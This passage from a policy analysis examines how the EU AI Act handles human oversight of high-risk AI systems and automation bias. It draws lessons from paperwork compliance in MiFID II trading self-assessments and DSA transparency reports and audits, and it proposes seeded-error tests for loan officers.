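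The AI Act does not rely on the overseer alone. Besides the duties on safe design and staffing, it requires providers to test their systems and, where appropriate, to train deployers (Article 9). Providers must also examine their data for bias (Article 10) and meet requirements for accuracy (Article 15). A provider therefore cannot lawfully sell a badly biased credit-scoring system, even if a loan officer will see the results.

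This reply answers much of Green's worry about false reassurance, at least for faults that a provider can find before the sale, but not his demand for evidence that the oversight works. The Act requires tests of the system but does not expressly require a trial with the people who will use it. A software company could test its model on 10,000 old loan applications without involving any loan officers. The test would measure how often the model is wrong, but not how often the officers notice its errors, which the bank also needs to know.

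Gaudeul and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiment and recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together, giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and having users justify their overrides. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the unit that ran the study, presents these findings as material for future standards and guidelines under the AI Act. The recommendations come from researchers inside the Commission and are not requirements of Article 14.

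The Act also leaves a gap in which systems Article 14 covers. A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only looks for patterns in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. For example, software might compare a loan officer's finished decisions with past ones and flag those that look unusual. If officers change their decision whenever the software flags it, the software is in effect deciding. Providers assess for themselves whether the exemption applies, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the criteria take no account of automation bias. The clause on awareness does not apply to exempt systems, because it covers only high-risk ones.

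### Who has to act, and how anyone could prove a breach

Article 14(4)(b) places the duty on the provider, although the bank controls several causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the staffing duty in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that the bank must also make its officers aware of automation bias. This is plausible, because training that left out the one bias the Act names would probably be inadequate. No court has tested this reading, because neither article applies yet.

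A breach would be difficult to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one wrong decision whether automation bias caused it. An authority could recreate the bank's working conditions in an experiment, but that would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert evidence is the only practical method for now. An expert could examine what the officers had been told and how long they spent on each file. If the records showed that an officer had confirmed 200 refusals at four seconds each, the expert could reasonably doubt that the officer had considered them, though the cause might be lack of time rather than automation bias.

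The expert would also need to know which decisions were wrong, and there may be no agreed answer when the question is one of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring. A provider states that its system will select candidates from every group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. An employer has ten male and ten female candidates, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's target. But with so few candidates, selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer might reasonably consider the selection fair. If an overseer accepts the selection, the reason could be either automation bias or sound judgement.

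Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, which would oblige providers to keep up with it. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be the most rigorous approach, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose such a costly test on every high-risk system. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper but also easier to complete without changing anything.

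Applicants may get more help from data protection law. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how much influence an automated score had on the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if it was decisively based on the score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. A bank whose officers almost always follow the score could therefore satisfy the AI Act's rules on awareness and staffing and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. An applicant would have to prove only how far the score determined the result, not what the officer was aware of.

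## Paperwork compliance and what the AI Act does about it

A bank can prove that every loan officer has taken a course on automation bias without knowing whether any of them would notice a wrong score. If the authorities accept the certificates even though the officers would miss the error, the result is paperwork compliance, meaning that the bank has documents but no control.

### Telling useful records from empty ones

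Documents can help people control a system. A trading firm that keeps a list of who may operate each algorithm can stop the right one faster, and a loan officer needs written instructions to interpret a score. Problems arise when a company or an authority treats a document as proof that control works.

One test of a compliance document is whether it would look different if human control had failed. A bank that gives its officers ten minutes for each file and one that expects 200 files a day can have the same oversight policy, training certificates and user manual, so none of these shows which bank's officers catch errors. Logs of the time spent on each file would differ between the banks, as would the results of a trial in which someone slipped wrong scores into the officers' work, but even these records are of little use if nobody reads them.

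Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described part of the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot examine an organisation's work directly, because there is too much of it or it is too specialised, so they examine the organisation's own system for checking the work. That gives the organisation a reason to build a system that is easy to audit, whether or not it improves the work.

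The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US laws against discrimination. The laws did not specify what employers had to do, so many adopted visible measures such as equal opportunity policies and grievance procedures. Some of these measures helped workers, but others changed little. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges gradually came to accept the existence of such measures as evidence of fair treatment.

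The AI Act could develop the same way, because it leaves "effectively" and "necessary" undefined. An authority with no measure of effective oversight may end up accepting whatever most companies do.

### The trading firms' annual self-assessment

RTS 6 requires a trading firm to annually review its algorithms, governance and approval procedures, business continuity plans and overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. The risk management function writes a validation report, which goes to internal audit, if the firm has one, and to senior management for approval. The firm must then fix any deficiencies identified in the report.

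ESMA's December 2020 *MiFID II consultation paper on algorithmic trading* reports that only a minority of national supervisors asked to see these assessments. Those that did considered them a good tool. But firms could choose their own format and had little guidance, so the level of detail varied too much for easy comparison.

Trading venues carry out similar assessments, and supervisors were blunter about these. They said the ones they had analysed seemed to be statements of compliance more than proper examinations of the venues' systems and controls. But a handful of venues told ESMA that the exercise had been useful. Some had only tidied up their control documents, while others had found deficiencies in how their systems worked. The reported improvements included a new trading system.

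ESMA wanted to introduce a standard format for self-assessments and require firms to submit them. A slight majority of consultation respondents opposed the format for trading firms, arguing that nobody had shown the existing assessments to be inadequate. In its final report of September 2021, ESMA (2021) dropped the format but insisted that a self-assessment must be more than a statement of compliance. It also recommended requiring firms to carry one out every two years instead of annually and to submit it.

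The exercise is still annual in ESMA's 2026 briefing. ESMA asks firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each relevant article and clearly justify their overall conclusion. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, has a template with the same structure.

An article-by-article format makes gaps easier to spot. When the FCA reviewed ten British trading firms in 2025, some self-assessments did not deal at all with required subjects such as outsourced IT and the training of compliance staff. The format does not prevent a firm from writing "compliant" under every heading, however. Compare two invented entries on the kill functionality:

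- "The firm has a kill functionality and a policy on its use."
- "On 12 March staff cancelled 3,400 test orders in 0.8 seconds, but 12 orders on one venue stayed open."

A firm whose kill functionality did not work could still have written the first entry.

The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review. Some firms had external auditors check theirs, which often led to recommendations and a list of actions. At other firms, staff tested algorithms without a formally documented procedure, which is the reverse of paperwork compliance. Even the firms with poor documents had adequate pre-trade controls, so a supervisor who relied on the documents alone would have underrated those firms.

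### Best-execution reports

MiFID II also requires firms to seek the best possible result for clients when carrying out orders, known as best execution. Trading venues used to publish detailed quarterly data on the prices, costs, speed and likelihood of execution they offered, and investment firms used to publish an annual list of their top five venues by use for each type of instrument. These reports were meant to inform investors, not to control algorithms, so they are evidence only of how a reporting duty can fail.

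The quarterly reports would have changed if execution had got worse, but hardly anyone used them. In February 2021 Parliament and the Council suspended them through Directive (EU) 2021/338, whose recitals describe them as rarely read and unsuited to meaningful comparison. A 2024 revision of MiFID II dropped both kinds of report.

The EU replaced figures for the public with a closer check on whether each firm's order execution policy works. The same revision required ESMA to write criteria for assessing whether these policies are effective, as A&O Shearman's *ESMA final report on order execution policy technical standards* explains. The change was made partly because firms had not sufficiently documented and demonstrated that they met their duty of best execution.

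### Standard phrases in the DSA's database

Platforms must send the Commission a clear and specific statement of reasons for each moderation decision. The statement is for a public database and must not contain personal data.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements submitted by shops, app stores and social media platforms over ten days in November 2023. One mandatory field gives platforms up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts and circumstances behind a decision. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half of the statements, entered the same text in 99.5% of its own. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok wrote only that the decision followed an investigation on its own initiative. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts.

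A standard sentence reads the same whether the platform removed a post for good reason or by mistake. AliExpress showed that more detail is possible even on a large scale by telling sellers, for example, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product. The notices other platforms sent users may have been more specific than the database entries. Kaushal and colleagues doubt that the generic entries are clear and specific enough for the DSA, but leave the legal question open.

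*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, examines 353 million statements from eight social media platforms during the database's first 100 days. All eight met the formal requirements, but most left out important optional details. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) partly blames the reporting tools, which let platforms comply formally while giving minimal or vague details.

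The Commission has since aligned the database with its common template for transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues tested the result on 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. They compared the number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms and conditions, according to the database and according to the platform's own report. In principle the two numbers should match:

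| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

YouTube reported well over 100 times as many actions as it entered in the database. X reported almost 21 million actions and entered none of them. On 52 days, X sent no statements of any kind. Half of the statements it did send arrived about a month or more after the decision, although the DSA requires platforms to submit them without undue delay.

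The platforms may have counted different things, and the data do not show which set of figures is more accurate. Either way, a common template has not made the figures reliable. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that platforms now report in a more uniform structure but still interpret the same terms differently.

### Risk reports and audits under the DSA

The first public risk assessments from very large platforms appeared in late 2024. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* described them as lengthy and often unwieldy. The Digital Services Act prescribes no method for them. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined the reports of eight social media platforms and found that each used its own approach, except Facebook and Instagram, which belong to the same company. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) reports that methods for these assessments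 are still missing. A reader therefore cannot tell whether one platform reports less risk than another because it is safer or because it measured differently.

Every year an outside auditor must check whether a very large platform complies with the DSA, including its duties on risk. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) described before the first audits took place. Most major platforms chose one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*.

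The Commission's rules on DSA audits let auditors go beyond documents by using measurements and experiments, including checks of algorithms, and require them to justify the size and selection of their samples. But the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that, on the risk duties, the first audits mostly examined paperwork. The auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had policies that broadly matched the law's formal requirements. Most of their opinions were positive. Only X received any negative ones, and auditors declined to give an opinion on four providers that the Commission was investigating.

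Checks of this kind are much more likely to reveal that a platform has no process than that its process does not work, which is the weakness Power described.

The overall verdicts in Digital Services Act audits look far harsher than the opinions on individual obligations. In the first year, 18 of 19 services had negative conclusions in their audit reports, with Wikipedia the exception, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second year, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative overall opinion. But only 11% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative in the first year and 6% in the second, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026).

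These figures are compatible because one failed obligation is enough to make the overall verdict negative. Suppose an auditor checks 30 obligations and the platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each one. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 84%

A negative overall verdict can therefore mean that a platform missed one minor requirement or that it failed badly. The fall from 11% to 6% may also reflect better controls, better documents or both. KPMG itself carries out DSA audits. Zornetta (2026) examined how auditors verified the transparency reports, starting from the premise that such reports can guide public policy only if someone can reliably check the platforms' claims.

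### What the drafters could have known

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ESMA had published its consultation paper four months earlier, and the best-execution reports had been suspended two months earlier. Power's book and Edelman's early work had been available for decades. The Commission's officials therefore had a recent and relevant warning from trading, where firms had to assess themselves every year but most supervisors did not ask for the results.

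The legislators who amended the proposal had access to ESMA's final report and to the description of how platforms pay their auditors. The evidence from the DSA came too late for them to use. The first large studies of the database appeared around the time of the political agreement in December 2023 or in the following months, and the first risk reports and audits came out after the AI Act had entered into force. The legislators can be criticised for overlooking the experience with trading, but not for ignoring the results from the DSA.

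### What the AI Act asks companies to record

For most uses on the Annex III list, providers assess their own systems, with no outside review required. A company selling credit-scoring software, for example, examines its technical documentation, checks that its quality management and design process match the rules, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Biometric systems need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment procedure.

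In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission considered internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards reasonable because the sector was innovative and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. This is a fair argument about 2021, when there were few qualified auditors. It also means the arrangement depends on the later enforcement.

The Act requires several kinds of record, and few of them would reveal that human oversight is failing:

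| Record | What it covers | Would it differ if oversight failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Includes an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs | Only if the provider chooses to test overseers |
| Declaration of conformity | The provider's statement that the system complies | No |
| Automatic logs | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | Possibly, if they include overrides and time spent |
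| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Includes how the deployer will implement oversight | No, because the deployer completes it before first use |
| Monitoring after release | How the system performs throughout its lifetime | Possibly, if the data include overseers' decisions |
| Serious incident reports | Serious harm linked to the system | Yes, but only once someone has noticed the harm |

The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports, which provide evidence of performance. But these tests cover the system's accuracy and robustness, not the people who oversee it.

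The logs could be more useful. The Act does not expressly require credit-scoring software to record whether an officer overrode a score or how long the officer had the file open, but a provider could easily include both. Even with those records, if officers follow the score in 97% of files, the system may be very good or the officers may be accepting scores without checking them. The bank can tell the difference only if it knows which scores were wrong.

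### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Parliament introduced the idea behind Article 27 in its June 2023 amendments to the Commission's proposal. The final article applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It therefore covers a bank that uses a credit-scoring system.

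Before first using the system, the bank must describe the process in which it will use it, for how long and how often, the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how it will implement human oversight and what it will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office and updates the assessment if any of these elements changes.

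Thinking through these questions may well improve the bank's plans. A manager who has to list the affected groups might realise that self-employed applicants need special attention. But the assessment describes oversight that has not yet begun, and the bank does not have to report a year later how many wrong refusals its officers caught.

Parliament's version would have barred a deployer from using a system if the deployer could not set out a detailed plan to reduce the risks it had found. The final Article 27 contains no such rule. The bank could record that the software is unreliable for self-employed people, add that officers will review borderline files, and start using it. Article 26 would still require the bank to suspend the system if it became dangerous.

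### Inspections and fines

Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can request a technical test of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether someone has broken the law. Anyone who believes a company has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority.

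These powers would let an inspector go beyond the paperwork and compare the bank's files with the officers' decisions to see whether anyone had noticed the errors. But the Act does not require authorities to do this regularly, and it sets no minimum number of inspections. The trading rules suggest that supervisors do not necessarily read the documents they have the right to request.

Fines give companies a reason to keep accurate records. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum is higher for breaching the main duties of providers and deployers. The fine for misleading information would apply to a bank that gave an authority invented training records, but not to one whose records were genuine and whose officers still accepted every score.

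### What critics and defenders expect

Some critics expected box-ticking from the start. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the detailed rules, and that providers would quickly assess their own compliance with those rules. Edelman's research gives a longer-term reason to worry. Consultants will sell banks a standard oversight policy, most banks will adopt it, and an authority may then hesitate to call common practice a breach. The DSA's database shows that platforms can quickly come to meet a duty to give specific reasons with a standard sentence, even when the results are public.

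Defenders of record-keeping reply that an authority cannot investigate what nobody wrote down, which was the Commission's reason for wanting traceability. A company that documents its system also commits itself to claims that an inspector can check. If the software company writes in its documentation that officers can reverse any refusal before it takes effect, and an inspector finds that the system sends refusal letters immediately, the authority can prove a breach without establishing what any officer was thinking.

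The research on platforms also supports the view that a bad record is more useful than no record if outsiders can check it. Trujillo and colleagues found the mismatches because the platforms had to publish two sets of figures. They also noticed that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Records can help people who sue for compensation, but only in some cases. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it may help a patient harmed by a faulty medical system, but not someone who was wrongly refused a loan. The Commission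 proposed a separate AI liability law that could have helped in more cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

The defenders' argument is strongest when claims are specific enough to be proved false. An inspector can check the bank's statement that officers can reverse a refusal before the letter goes out, but has nothing to check if the bank writes only that its oversight is "robust and effective".

### Testing the overseers

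The most direct way to test whether overseers catch errors is to deliberately insert errors into their work. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to the X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. EU aviation security rules set technical requirements for this software.

A bank could do something similar with invented applicants. It would create a complete file for someone who can clearly afford the loan, attach a score of 35 and place the file among an officer's ordinary work. If the officer refuses the loan, the software records a missed error and reveals that the case was a test. No real applicant suffers, and the result depends on what the officer did.

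The main difficulty is the number of test files needed. If an officer really catches 40% of wrong scores, a test with 25 files could easily produce a result anywhere from about 21% to 59% by chance. To measure the rate to within five percentage points, the bank would need about 370 files, or more than 60 hours of work at ten minutes each. Pooling the results of a whole team would make more sense.

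The bank must also measure how often officers overturn correct scores, because a reviewer who does this too often adds more errors than they remove. This takes even more files. If the true rate is 3%, the bank needs about 1,100 correctly scored files to measure it to within one percentage point. These files can be real applications, but someone has to establish independently that each score was right.

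Seeded errors have other drawbacks:

- The bank can insert only the kinds of error it has thought of. If nobody suspects that the system misjudges seasonal workers, no test file will include one.
- Officers may learn to recognise the invented files, especially if the bank reuses them.
- Staff may see the tests as surveillance, and their representatives may object if managers use the results to discipline individuals.
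- The tests can change the behaviour they measure. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who study visual search, reported in 2005 that people miss rare targets far more often than common ones. Officers who regularly meet planted errors may therefore become more alert, which is good for applicants but makes the measured rate unrepresentative of a bank that runs no tests.

Other sectors would need different methods. A trading firm could trigger a false alert in its test environment and time how long staff take to find and stop the right algorithm. For platforms, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, propose that auditors sample content and have it analysed against the law and the platform's rules. A sample taken before moderation shows what users try to post, and one taken afterwards shows what the platform missed. The second sample excludes deleted posts, so an auditor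 who used it alone would not see wrongful removals. Sekwenz and colleagues also concede that a perfect reference sample is usually impossible to get, partly because people disagree about what breaks the rules.

The AI Act would allow most of this without an amendment. The AI Office could add a question about test results to its template for Article 27, at least for updated assessments, and a provider could build test files into its software and recommend them in the instructions for use. Banks could also share the testing. If a company sells its scoring system to 50 banks and each bank runs eight test files, the company has 400 results, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often officers catch a wrong score. But that estimate would be an average, and a bank whose officers handle 200 files a day could perform far worse than the rest. Eight files would be too few to prove it.
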